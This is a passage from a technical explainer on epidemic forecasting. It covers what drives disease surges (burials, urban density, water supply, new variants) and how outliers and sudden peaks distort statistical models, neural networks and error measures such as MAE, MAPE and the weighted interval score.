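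The model that allowed burial practices to change fitted the data much better. Its simulation of Liberia produced 10,628 cases, compared with 26,920 if every burial had remained traditional. But neither version forecast well until it included data from October or November 2014, when exponential growth had already ended. In the model, most of the shift to safe burials came after the peak.

The evidence that burials caused the change is indirect. Hayashi and Eisenberg had no continuous record of how families buried their dead, so they inferred changes in burial practice from the same cases those changes were supposed to explain. More burial teams and treatment centres arrived during the same months, and they acknowledge that their model cannot fully separate the effect of these interventions from that of people changing their minds. The 85 infections after the funeral are much more direct evidence,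 because investigators traced them to one event.

### City size and crowding

A city's population density barely changes from week to week, so density alone cannot explain when a surge begins. It can affect how quickly an infection spreads once something else has started the rise, and how sharp the peak becomes.

Dalziel, Kissler and colleagues (2018), in *Urbanization and humidity shape the intensity of influenza epidemics in U.S. cities*, compared influenza-like illness in 603 US postal areas, most of them centred on a city, between 2002 and 2008. They measured how strongly each season's cases were concentrated in a few weeks:

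v = 1 / (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the season's cases that occur in week i. The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which is larger when cases are spread more evenly. For 1,000 cases, v is 0.33 if they are spread evenly over 20 weeks (50 a week) and 0.62 if they are spread evenly over five (200 a week). These values are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because v depends only on shares, a city that consistently records half its cases gets the same value as it would if it recorded them all.

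Smaller cities had more concentrated epidemics, and the differences between cities persisted from year to year. These differences were about as large as the effect of the new influenza strain that made the 2003–04 season unusually intense.

Crowded cities have flatter influenza epidemics, which Dalziel and colleagues explain by humidity. Influenza viruses survive longer in dry winter air and can therefore infect people at a greater distance. Humidity matters less in crowded homes, offices and trains because people are so close together, and the virus can also spread there outside the peak season. By midwinter, more people in a large city are therefore already immune. In a small city, most infections occur only once the air is dry, when many people are still susceptible.

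The team measured the differences in concentration, but its explanation for them depends on a model. For each city, the team used the illness data to estimate how much transmission was independent of humidity. These estimates were higher in cities that were larger and more crowded according to census data, which supports the explanation because the census is a separate source. But the team inferred the build-up of immunity from the model.

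*Urban contact patterns shape respiratory syncytial virus epidemics with implications for vaccination* found the same pattern for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of severe chest infections in infants, with less concentrated epidemics in densely populated US counties. By contrast, *Seasonal characteristics of influenza vary regionally across US* did not find population to be a strong predictor of how influenza is distributed over the year. It used a different measure and larger areas, and according to the paper, either could have hidden the relationship.

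A flatter peak doesn't necessarily mean fewer infections. *Effect of Rapid Urbanization in Mainland China on the Seasonal Influenza Epidemic* found that the share of people who caught influenza was lowest where about 55% of the population lived in cities, and higher where that percentage was smaller or larger. The paper suggests that denser cities increase contacts in public places, while smaller urban households reduce transmission at home.

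The water supply can affect dengue risk more than the number of people does. The review *Rethinking Dengue Preparedness in the Era of Climate Change* describes how uncovered water containers, uncollected waste and an unreliable water supply create mosquito breeding sites in informal settlements. *Interactions between climate change, urban infrastructure and mobility are driving dengue emergence* found that places in Vietnam with more urban growth over the previous ten years had less dengue. The risk was highest where about a quarter of households had an improved water supply.

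Commuting links these places. Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues found that commuter data generally improved their forecasts, especially for municipalities with many incoming travellers relative to their population. The improvement almost disappeared when restrictions reduced travel.

A city's past epidemics reflect its density and commuting, so a model fitted to several seasons from the same city can learn how sharp its peaks usually are. A model fitted to many cities may forecast too low a peak for the smaller ones. Past seasons help little when the settlement is new. Floods in Pakistan had driven an estimated 634,000 people into camps by early September 2022, according to *Public health round-up* (2022), and data from earlier seasons could not show how infections would spread there.

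### Combined causes and new variants

Many surges have more than one cause. In Sindh, the flood left stagnant water where mosquitoes could breed, damaged 520 health facilities and left 6 million people without sanitation at home, according to ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service. More mosquitoes, delayed treatment and life in temporary shelters could each have added to the malaria outbreak, but the case counts show only their combined effect.

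São Paulo's 2015 dengue epidemic also depended on several conditions. A long drought lowered reservoirs and rivers relative to the supply pipes, which interrupted the water supply even though the city had a good pipe network. Households then stored water indoors. Lowe and colleagues attribute the unprecedented outbreak to this storage. Their national results make that plausible but do not show how many of the city's cases the storage caused.

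A test of a proposed cause is better if it also counts the times when the same conditions occurred and no surge followed, because it is easy to find an unusual event before any surge. Lowe and colleagues' dengue model passed much of this test, since it reproduced both the years with widespread outbreaks and the years with little dengue. But it also estimated a peak in Acre state in 2014 that never happened.

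A new variant of a virus can start a surge even if policy, weather and behaviour stay the same. It may spread more easily or infect people who are immune to older variants. At first, it causes so few cases that a decline in the older variant can hide its growth. In the hypothetical example below, cases of the old variant fall by 20% a week while cases of the new one double.

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
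|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old variant | 990 | 792 | 634 | 507 | 406 | 324 | 260 | 208 |
| New variant | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
| Total | 1,000 | 812 | 674 | 587 | 566 | 644 | 900 | 1,488 |

The total falls for four weeks, and a model fitted to it would probably forecast a further decline, even though the new variant grows at a constant rate throughout. Laboratories that sequence patient samples could detect the coming surge while the total is still falling, if they test enough samples and publish the results quickly.

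Variants are also an easy explanation for a forecast that has failed. Houdroge and colleagues mention P.1, a variant that emerged in Brazil and that later studies estimated to be 1.4 to 2.4 times as transmissible as earlier ones, as a possible reason for errors in their projections. P.1 may have affected individual cities, but it cannot explain why most of the projections failed, because recorded cases fell within the projected range more often in the Brazilian locations (46%) than across all locations (38%).

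## How an extreme value distorts a forecasting model

An extreme count can distort a model in three ways, whether it comes from a flood, a new variant or a cleared backlog. The model uses the count as an input, which pulls the next few forecasts towards it, an effect statisticians call carry-over. The count can also bias the model's parameters, which are estimated from data that include it. It also makes the series look more variable than it normally is, which widens the prediction intervals. Carry-over fades within weeks, but the other two effects last as long as the extreme value stays in the data used to fit the model.

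### Carry-over into the next forecasts

Simple exponential smoothing moves its level L a fraction α of the way towards each new count Y:

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + α (Yₜ − Lₜ₋₁)

The level is also the forecast for the following week. In both hypothetical series, the level is 100 until week 11, when the count jumps to 400. If α is 0.5, the level rises to 250. In series A, where the jump is a backlog, the next count is 100 and the forecast is 150 too high. The error then halves with each week that the count stays at 100. In series B, where the jump reflects an epidemic, the next count is 800 and the forecast is 550 too low. The level then rises to 525 as incidence begins to fall, so the forecast for week 13 is too high.

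The table gives the forecast minus the count, so positive numbers mean that the forecast was too high.

| Weight α | Series | Week 12 | Week 13 | Week 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | +60 | +48 | +38.4 |
| 0.2 | B | −640 | −112 | +210.4 |
| 0.5 | A | +150 | +75 | +37.5 |
| 0.5 | B | −550 | +125 | +362.5 |
| 0.9 | A | +270 | +27 | +2.7 |
| 0.9 | B | −430 | +357 | +335.7 |

With a smoothing weight α, an isolated outlier of size ω adds α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ω to the forecast for the kth week after it. These additions sum to ω for any weight, so a backlog of 300 cases adds a total of 300 to later forecasts, and the weight determines only how quickly they are added. Medina, Findley and Doumbia (2008), in *State–Space Forecasting of Schistosoma haematobium Time-Series in Niono, Mali*, describe a large weight as shortening the method's memory. A short memory improves the forecast in the first week of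 an epidemic but worsens it in the first week after a backlog.

If the jump is a level shift and the count stays at 400, the errors in series A change sign. With a weight of 0.5, the forecasts are then too low by 150, 75 and 37.5.

Models that estimate growth can react more strongly. Suppose the forecaster adds a trend to exponential smoothing and updates the trend with a weight of 0.5 as well. After week 11, the level is 250 and the trend is 75 cases a week. The forecast is 325 for week 12 and 550 for week 15, although the only evidence of growth is one count.

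The renewal equation multiplies the error. If each infection leads to the next exactly one week later, Rₜ is the week's count divided by the previous week's, which is 4 in week 11. Holding Rₜ at 4 gives forecasts of 1,600 cases for week 12 and 6,400 for week 13, far too many for either series. Estimating Rₜ over four weeks lowers it to 700 / 400 = 1.75 and the week 12 forecast to 700, which is close to the 800 cases in series B but 600 too high for series A. Once series A returns to 100, the one-week estimate drops to 0.25, and the model forecasts only 25 cases for the next week.

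ARIMA models have the opposite problem in a surge. In *A Novel Approach for Predicting Epidemiological Forecasting Parameters Based on Real-Time Signals*, Molinas, Quilodrán Casas and colleagues (2023) expect these models to perform very poorly when COVID-19 cases grow abruptly, until the models adjust to the new trend. The paper does not test this, but the first forecast for series B in the table shows the same delay.

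### Bias in the fitted parameters

The simplest autoregressive model, AR(1), predicts that a fixed share φ of this week's deviation from the normal level will remain next week:

xₜ = φ xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here x is the deviation and e is random noise. The usual estimate of φ is approximately the sum of the products of neighbouring deviations divided by the sum of their squares:

φ̂ = Σ xₜxₜ₋₁ / Σ xₜ²

Suppose the true φ is 0.8, the counts have a standard deviation of 20, and the series has 100 weeks. The lower sum is then about 100 × 20² = 40,000, and the upper sum is 0.8 times as large, or 32,000. If a backlog adds 300 cases to one week, the lower sum grows by about 300² = 90,000. The upper sum barely changes on average, because the neighbouring weeks are as likely to be below the normal level as above it. The estimate of φ falls to 32,000 / 130,000, or about 0.25.

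This bias makes the model respond too little to later changes. After a week with 40 cases more than normal, the correct model forecasts 32 more than normal for the next week, while the biased model forecasts only 10 more. The backlog therefore makes the forecasts right after it too high, but also makes the model slower to follow the next real surge.

An epidemic biases the estimate differently because its high weeks are consecutive. In series B, the deviations in those weeks are 300, 700 and 300. They add 420,000 to the numerator and 670,000 to the denominator, far more than the ordinary weeks contribute.

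| Disturbance in the 100 weeks | Estimate if φ is 0.8 | Estimate if φ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Backlog of 300 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Epidemic as in series B | 0.64 | 0.60 |

After the epidemic, the two estimates are almost the same, even though the ordinary weeks behave very differently. The model now fits the three epidemic weeks better than the other 97.

Exponential smoothing has a similar bias if the program chooses α by minimising past squared errors. After a backlog of 300, the squared errors in the following weeks add up to 300² × α / (2 − α). This is 10,000 for an α of 0.2 but almost 74,000 for 0.9, so a past backlog pushes the program towards a low α.

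Outliers can also affect which model the forecaster chooses, as Chen and Liu note. The Malian system, which forecast clinic visits for a parasitic disease, compared 15 versions of exponential smoothing every month and kept the best one, so a single unusual month could change which version it kept.

### Inflated uncertainty and the timing of the outlier

In the AR(1) example, the standard deviation of the model's errors is 20 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 12 without the backlog. The backlog raises the variance of the series from 400 to 1,300 and lowers the estimate of φ from 0.8 to 0.25, so the estimated standard deviation of the errors rises to √(1,300 × (1 − 0.25²)), or about 35. The 95% prediction interval widens from 24 cases on either side of the forecast to 68.

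These wide intervals are still unlikely to cover a surge. If the model forecasts 100 cases, the upper limit is now 168, far below 400. In ordinary weeks, the interval is almost three times as wide as it should be.

Ledolter (1989), in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, calculated how much ignoring an additive outlier increases the forecast error. He separated the increase into the outlier's carry-over into the forecast and the bias it causes in the estimated parameters. In the cases he examined, the total increase was small unless the outlier occurred close to the forecast date. But the prediction intervals were quite sensitive to outliers, because one extreme value raises the estimated variance.

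The example fits this pattern once the carry-over has faded. In later ordinary weeks, the typical one-week error rises from 12 cases to about 16, while the interval becomes nearly three times as wide. A backlog of 300 cases is extreme, at 15 times the standard deviation of the counts. A backlog of 60 cases would lower the estimate of φ only to 0.73 and raise the typical error by less than 1%, but it would still make the intervals 18% wider.

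Chen and Liu (1993) note that the carry-over can be substantial when an outlier is at or near the end of the series. They also examine what happens when the analyst misclassifies the outlier. In the smoothing example, treating a backlog as a level shift would raise the next forecast from 250 to 400, and treating a real level shift as a backlog would lower it to 100. Either mistake would increase the error from 150 to 300.

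An old outlier therefore mainly affects the prediction intervals, while a recent one mainly affects the forecast itself. Epidemic forecasters face recent outliers whenever incidence starts to rise.

### How neural networks learn from extreme values

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters in many small steps, most often to reduce the squared error of its forecasts. The derivative of e² is 2e, so the correction to a forecast grows in proportion to its error, e. An error of 500 cases produces a correction fifty times as large as an error of 10 does, and adds 2,500 times as much to the total squared error. If the error of 500 comes from a backlog of late-reported cases, the network changes its parameters to fit a reporting delay.

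The error measure also determines what the network forecasts when the future is uncertain. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) explains that squared error favours the mean of the possible outcomes and absolute error the median. Suppose nine out of ten jumps to 400 cases in the training data were backlogs followed by 100 cases, and the tenth was an epidemic followed by 800. After every such jump, an ideal network would forecast 170 cases if trained on squared error and 100 if trained on absolute error. The forecast of 100 would be right nine times out of ten but 700 cases too low in the epidemic.

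An extreme value also distorts scaling. Networks train poorly on large raw numbers, so modellers first rescale the counts, for example by dividing them all by the largest. If weekly counts range from 80 to 120, they cover the top third of the scale from 0 to 1. Adding a single backlog week of 4,000 squeezes them between 0.02 and 0.03. A network could in principle still learn their pattern, but training ends after a limited number of steps, and such small differences produce only tiny corrections. If one network learns from many regions, each scaled by its own maximum, the region with the backlog has little influence on training. Scaling by the mean and standard deviation is also vulnerable because outliers distort both, as the forecasting software company Nixtla explains in a tutorial.

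Each outlier also appears in many training examples. A network that predicts each week from the previous 16 turns 100 weeks of data into 84 training examples. A backlog reported in one week in the middle of the series is an input in 16 of them and the target in one more, so it affects about a fifth of the examples.

Real surges are rare. Ten years of weekly influenza counts contain about 520 weeks but only about ten season starts. Squared error gives these weeks extra influence because their errors are large, but the data still include only a few of the growth rates an epidemic could have. Possibly none of the ten starts resembles a surge caused by a new variant or a flood.

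### Forecasts above the training range

Decision trees and random forests cannot forecast a count higher than the largest in their training data. A decision tree sorts the training weeks into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the latest count was above 250. Its forecast is the average of the counts that followed the weeks in the matching group, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees, so it has the same limit. If the training data never exceeded 400 cases, both models would miss the 800 cases in series B, even if the growth were obvious.

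Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The sum can slightly exceed the largest training value, but the forecast stops rising once the latest counts pass the highest threshold in any of the trees.

The same property limits the damage from a wrong input. If all thresholds lie below 400, a latest count of 400 and one of 40,000 produce the same forecast. An extreme value among the training targets does more harm. If 100 cases followed each of four weeks in a group and 400 followed the fifth, the group's forecast is the mean, 160.

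Modellers can partly avoid the ceiling by training the trees on growth rates instead of counts. The model can then forecast record incidence, but not growth faster than any in its training data.

How a neural network forecasts above its training range depends on its design. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of a standard ReLU network consists of straight segments, so its forecast follows a straight line far outside the training data. The slope of that line depends largely on the training weeks with the highest counts. Those weeks lie around past peaks, where incidence was about to fall, so the network may forecast a decline when a larger epidemic reaches the same level and is still growing.

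A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, behaves more like a tree-based model. Its output layer receives only values between −1 and 1, so with the usual linear output, its forecasts level off however large the inputs become.

### Experiments with contaminated data

Researchers can measure these effects by adding artificial outliers to a series and comparing the forecasts with and without them. The main experiments use electricity, traffic, cash or weather data. These series are usually much longer than disease records and have more regular cycles, so the effects may be larger or smaller for epidemics.

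A few outliers in the training data can substantially increase a model's forecast error. *Monte Carlo EM for Deep Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested this on electricity data by adding or subtracting a spike at about 0.4% of the training points. The average test error of a simple neural network rose by 35%, from 0.155 to 0.209. This is partly because each point is used in many training windows. If 0.4% of the points are outliers at random, about a third of all 100-point windows contain at least one.

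Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared squared-error and absolute-error training in *RobustTSF*. They trained a small LSTM on data contaminated in three ways and tested it on clean data. They raised some points by half a standard deviation, replaced some with the series' average as if the true reading were missing, and added large random spikes in either direction to others. The table shows the average absolute error, in standard deviations of the series, with 30% of the points contaminated.

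| Training data | Electricity, squared | Electricity, absolute | Traffic, squared | Traffic, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.187 | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.194 |
| Shifted up | 0.239 | 0.206 | 0.233 | 0.231 |
| Set to the average | 0.305 | 0.225 | 0.446 | 0.295 |
| Random spikes | 0.227 | 0.210 | 0.292 | 0.233 |

Squared-error training was worse in every contaminated case, although the difference was negligible for the shifted traffic data. At least one other type of contamination did more harm than the spikes. One likely reason is that the spikes go both up and down and partly cancel out, unlike reporting backlogs. The results are somewhat optimistic because the best of 30 training rounds was chosen using the test data.

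The position of the outliers also affected the error. In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues contaminated only the inputs of the training examples, at the start, middle or end of each window. With 20% contamination by the upward shift, the traffic error stayed at 0.194 for outliers at the start but rose to 0.236 for outliers at the end. In exchange-rate data with readings set to the average, the error rose from 0.047 to 0.050 for outliers at the start and to 0.214 for outliers at the end. The test data were clean, so carry-over cannot explain the increase. More likely, the network learned to rely less on the most recent values, much as the backlog lowered the AR(1) coefficient.

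They also tested random spikes that could persist. When each outlier had a 10% chance of continuing to the next point, squared-error training gave an error of 0.206. At 90%, the error rose to 0.479, while with absolute-error training it stayed at about 0.2. Persistent outliers resemble a backlog that an office clears over several weeks. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of persistence, because the higher probability also raises the contaminated share of the data from 25% to 75%.

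None of these tests contains an outlier that marks the start of a real change. Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025), in *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, came closer, using data on cash withdrawals. They trained six neural networks on normal data and then added a disturbance, modelled on a real event, that rises quickly and fades. The disturbance affected only the input in one test, as in series A, and continued into the forecast period in the other, as an epidemic would.

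The average error rose by 0.4% to 19% when the disturbance affected only the input, and by 9% to 59% when it continued into the forecast period. Failing to follow a real change thus increased the error more than reacting to a temporary one, but the comparison is uneven because the temporary disturbances began in the first half of the input window and had largely faded by the forecast date, whereas the continuing ones began near its end. The first test therefore provides little evidence of how a backlog in the latest week would affect forecasts. With typical settings, the continuing disturbances had also passed their peak before the forecast began, so the networks had to follow a decline, which is easier than anticipating further growth in week 11 of series B.

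### Foundation models

If a forecaster uses a foundation model without further training, local outliers cannot bias its parameters, because they are already fixed. A backlog in one region's counts is still part of the input, from which the model derives both its forecast and its prediction intervals. Further training on the local series brings back the risk of parameter bias.

Yu and colleagues added outliers to a regular wave and compared two pretrained models, Chronos and its successor Chronos-Bolt. Chronos-Bolt's forecasts became steadily worse as the outliers grew. The model converts counts into internal values that grow with the count, so a very large count dominates the rest of the input. Chronos rounds its input values, which reduces the apparent size of an outlier. It was more accurate than Chronos-Bolt when the outliers were few and fairly small, but its results varied more, partly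 because it sometimes forecast outliers. The wave's pattern never changes, so the experiment cannot show whether Chronos would also underestimate the start of an epidemic.

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, none of them tree-based, on energy and weather data. It altered the models' input but scored every forecast against the unaltered future values. One alteration was a brief shock. Another gave the recent data a false new trend, level and seasonal pattern and removed blocks of observations around the change. The table shows the squared error on clean data and its median increase after each alteration.

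| Model | Clean error | Brief shock | False new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 1.238 | 0% | 27,400% |
| ARIMA | 0.999 | −1% | 27,800% |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0% | 9% |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 3% | 69,000% |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 8% | 87,200% |

Brief shocks raised the error of every model by 18% or less, but the test largely leaves out the outliers that Ledolter found most harmful. A forecast that repeats the last value changes only if that value changes, and the median increase in its error was zero, so the shock usually missed the latest observation.

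The three foundation models in the study, Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, had the largest errors after the false new pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models depend on patterns learned in pretraining and cannot adapt when the input does not follow them. The models may also have extended the false trend, since their errors were larger than those from repeating the last value.

A weak response to recent values could also explain the LSTM's resistance. A model that hardly responds to them does well in this test because the new pattern never continues, but it would miss a real surge, where the pattern does continue. The experiment measures how well a model withstands series A but does not test it on series B.

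Forecasters cannot easily predict which surges will be unfamiliar to a foundation model. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the training collections are so large and varied that it is unclear what counts as a departure from them. A model may have learned from thousands of sudden rises in electricity demand or web traffic, but that does not show whether it can recognise one in hospital admissions.

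## How sudden peaks distort measures of forecast error

Forecasters compare models by averaging their errors over many weeks. A single peak can dominate this average, so the models' ranking may depend on that week and on the choice of error measure. A hypothetical ten-week record shows how much the measures differ. In each of nine ordinary weeks, the forecast is 110 cases and the count is 100. In the peak week, the forecast is 300 and the count is 800.

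### One peak in five measures

The *mean absolute error* (MAE) averages the distance between each count Y and its forecast F over n weeks:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |Yₜ − Fₜ|

The nine ordinary weeks add 10 each and the peak adds 500, so the MAE is 590 / 10 = 59.

The *root mean squared error* (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging and then takes the square root:

RMSE = √((1/n) Σ (Yₜ − Fₜ)²)

When the errors are squared, each of the nine ordinary weeks adds 100 to the total and the peak adds 250,000. The RMSE is about 158, and it would still be about 158 if all nine ordinary forecasts had been perfect.

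The *mean absolute percentage error* (MAPE) divides each error by the count. Its symmetric version (sMAPE) divides by the average of the count and the forecast:

MAPE = (100%/n) Σ |Yₜ − Fₜ| / |Yₜ|

sMAPE = (100%/n) Σ 2|Yₜ − Fₜ| / (|Yₜ| + |Fₜ|)

The MAPE is only 15%, although the forecast missed 500 of the 800 cases in the peak week.

The *logarithmic error*, |log Yₜ − log Fₜ|, depends only on the ratio of the count to the forecast. The table uses natural logarithms.

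| Error | Ordinary week | Peak week | Average | Peak's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 10 | 500 | 59 | 85% |
| Squared | 100 | 250,000 | 25,090 | 99.6% |
| Percentage | 10% | 62.5% | 15% | 41% |
| Symmetric percentage | 9.5% | 90.9% | 18% | 51% |
| Logarithmic | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 53% |

These differences can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose another model forecasts 140 in the ordinary weeks and 400 in the peak week. Its RMSE of 132 is better than the first model's 158, but its MAE of 76 and MAPE of 41% are both worse.

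An evaluator could make the result robust by using the median absolute error instead of the mean. The median here is 10, and it would still be 10 if the forecast had missed the peak by 5,000 cases. Using the median protects the evaluation from a reporting artefact but also hides a complete failure to forecast a surge.

MAPE also favours low forecasts. In the earlier example of series A and B, the count after the jump to 400 is 100 if the jump was a backlog and 800 if an epidemic has begun. Forecasting 100 risks an error of 87.5%, while forecasting 800 risks one of 700%. Forecasting 100 therefore gives the lower expected MAPE unless the chance of an epidemic is above 89%. With absolute error, the threshold is 50%.

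The best point forecast to publish therefore depends on the error measure. The review *Operational Research* (2023) cites work by Kolassa and concludes that judging one point forecast by several measures makes little sense. Evaluators often do so anyway. For example, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) calculates the RMSE from the medians of epidemic forecasts, although the mean minimises expected squared error.

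### Spikes in the training data and counts near zero

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a different way to compare series of different sizes. Their *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE) divides the MAE by the average error of a last-value forecast in the training data:

MASE = MAE / ((1/(N − 1)) Σ |Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁|)

The sum runs over the N weeks of training data. A MASE of 2 means the errors were about twice as large as those of the last-value forecast during training.

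A spike in the training data makes later errors look small. Suppose the training data have 51 weeks and counts usually change by 10 each week. The ten-week record then has a MASE of 59 / 10 = 5.9. If an office had added a backlog of 300 cases to one training week, two of the 50 changes would be about 300. The average change would rise to 21.6, and the MASE would fall to 2.7 for the same forecasts.

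Counts near zero cause the opposite problem. If a holiday cuts the recorded count to 10 when the forecast was 100, the percentage error is 900%. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that one unexpectedly low value can dominate the MAPE. If the count is zero, the percentage error is infinite or undefined. The sMAPE cannot exceed 200%, but when the count is zero it equals 200% for any positive forecast, whether 1 case or 1,000.

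MASE can become extremely large when the training data hardly change. If a region had a single case in 51 weeks, the average weekly change is 0.04, and a later error of 100 cases gives a MASE of 2,500. In the benchmark by Panja and colleagues, the MASE of short-term dengue forecasts for Taiwan ranges from 0.151 for the foundation model TimesFM to 4,174.9 for N-BEATS, a neural network. They average MASE over 21 series, so one or two regions with almost no dengue in the training data could account for most of the larger figure. For some other datasets with many zeros, they left out the sMAPE or MASE because the values were unstable.

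### The weighted interval score

Forecast hubs mostly use the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which covers the whole range of a probabilistic forecast. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build it from the score of a single prediction interval. If the interval runs from l to u and should contain the count y with probability 1 − α, its score is

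IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if the count lies inside the interval. The WIS combines K such intervals with the median m of the forecast:

WIS = (½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ) / (K + ½)

Forecast hubs commonly compute the weighted interval score (WIS) from 11 prediction intervals, from 10% to 98%. The score is measured in cases, and lower is better. For a single-number forecast, the WIS equals the absolute error.

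Suppose the forecast for the peak week had a median of 300 and a single 80% interval from 200 to 450. Since α is 0.2, each case beyond the interval adds 10 points to the interval score. The interval score is 250 + 10 × 350 = 3,750, and the WIS is (250 + 375) / 1.5 = 417. An ordinary week with a median of 110 and an interval from 90 to 130 has a WIS of 6. The peak week then makes up 89% of the ten-week total WIS, slightly more than its share of the total absolute error.

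Raising the upper limit of an interval from 450 to 700 would have lowered the score in the peak week by 150 points. In an ordinary week, the same increase adds about 17 points. The higher limit therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of such a peak is above 10%, which is the probability that an 80% interval should leave above its upper limit. Statisticians call a score *proper* if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe.

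The *logarithmic score*, which FluSight used in its early years, is also proper but treats a missed peak differently, because it depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the observed value. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a narrower one with a mean of 80 when the count turns out to be 190. The first gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread made 190 slightly less improbable. The second gets the better WIS (88 against 104, where lower is better) because its values were closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues argue that the second would have been more useful to a hospital, since its 95th percentile was 128 beds instead of 118. But the WIS also penalises overconfidence less. Two FluSight models with accurate central forecasts but too little probability on extreme values did well on the WIS and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic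 score.

The WIS grows with the number of cases even if forecasts are equally good. If counts vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, a forecaster who knows the true distribution can expect a WIS of about 6 when the mean is 100 and 45 when it is 800. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, estimated this growth for the ensemble of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. When the predicted number of cases two weeks ahead was ten times as high, the WIS was about 7.5 times as high. A worse score during a wave therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become worse.

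*Relative WIS* divides a model's average WIS by that of a baseline forecast for the same weeks and places. A value below 1 means the model did better. The ratio adjusts for the difficulty of the period, but a peak can still dominate both averages. Suppose the peak is the last of the ten weeks and the baseline repeats the previous week's count. The baseline's errors are zero in the ordinary weeks and 700 in the peak week, an average of 70. The model's average is 59, so its relative score is 0.84, although the baseline was better in nine of the ten weeks.

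Error ratios also depend on the baseline. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of wastewater data in disease forecasting, uses ARIMA as its baseline instead of the last observed value, so its ratios are not comparable with those of most forecasting hubs.

Missing forecasts also bias the comparison. A team that skipped the peak week would have an MAE of 10 instead of 59. Hubs therefore often compare models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both submitted. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of the ratios between its score and each other model's score in these comparisons.

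### Numbers of patients or rates of growth

Bosse and colleagues recommend that evaluators also take the logarithm of forecasts and counts before calculating the WIS, mainly because epidemics grow by multiplication. Suppose cases double each week, rising from 100 to 400 in two weeks. A forecaster who expects them to triple each week predicts 900, an error of 500. Another, whose weekly growth factor is too low by the same ratio (1.33 instead of 2), predicts 178, an error of 222. On the logarithmic scale, both errors are 0.81. The ordinary WIS thus penalises underestimating growth less than overestimating it by the same ratio.

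Taking logarithms also gives quiet periods and small countries more influence. Bosse and colleagues tested this on seven models that forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European countries from March 2021 to December 2022. On the ordinary scale, the largest penalties tended to come at peaks, when models forecast further growth but cases were already falling. On the logarithmic scale, models were penalised more for missing an upswing from a low level. The hub's ensemble came first on both scales, but the scores of other models changed considerably; one that often forecast too many cases did better on the logarithmic scale.

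Small counts are still a problem because zero has no logarithm. The usual solution is to add a constant, often 1, to every forecast and count. When Bosse and colleagues added only 0.001, the countries with the fewest cases had the most influence on the average. The hub's baseline did worse on the logarithmic scale because its intervals often included zero, which made them extremely wide in relative terms.

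Bracher and colleagues defend the ordinary scale because they think a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur should receive a worse score than a forecast of 2 when 4 occur. The percentage error is the same in both cases, but a hospital that plans for 200 patients and receives 400 is 200 beds short. The logarithmic scale is better for judging whether a model recognised growth early, and the ordinary scale is better for judging whether it predicted the burden on hospitals. Early recognition is most valuable while counts are still low, so an evaluation of surge forecasts needs both scales.

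Taking the logarithm of the scores, rather than of the forecasts and counts before scoring, makes the score improper and can favour overconfident forecasts. Dividing the WIS by the count observed later can also make it improper. For a single-number forecast, this division gives the percentage error, and a forecaster would get the best expected score by ignoring an epidemic that has an 85% chance of happening. Adiga and colleagues nevertheless use the percentage error in their outbreak benchmark, where the best model also depends on the measure used.

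### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that scoring only the weeks in which a surge occurred favours forecasters who always predict disaster. Scoring this way can seem natural because people want to know who predicted the surge. In the earlier example, nine out of ten jumps to 400 cases are backlogs and the tenth is an epidemic. An alarmist who forecasts 800 after every jump has an average error of 630, compared with 70 for someone who always forecasts 100. If the evaluator scores only the epidemics, and so ignores the nine false alarms, the alarmist's error is 0 and the other forecaster's is 700.

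Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise that made up two-thirds of the variance. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly. An "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5 standard deviations. A third always forecast the long-run average.

| Forecaster | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
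|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster scored by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. Most of these outcomes were extreme partly because the noise happened to be high, which nobody could have predicted. Even perfect forecasts therefore look too low afterwards. When the noise was small, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme outcomes, so the problem is greatest for events that are hard to predict.

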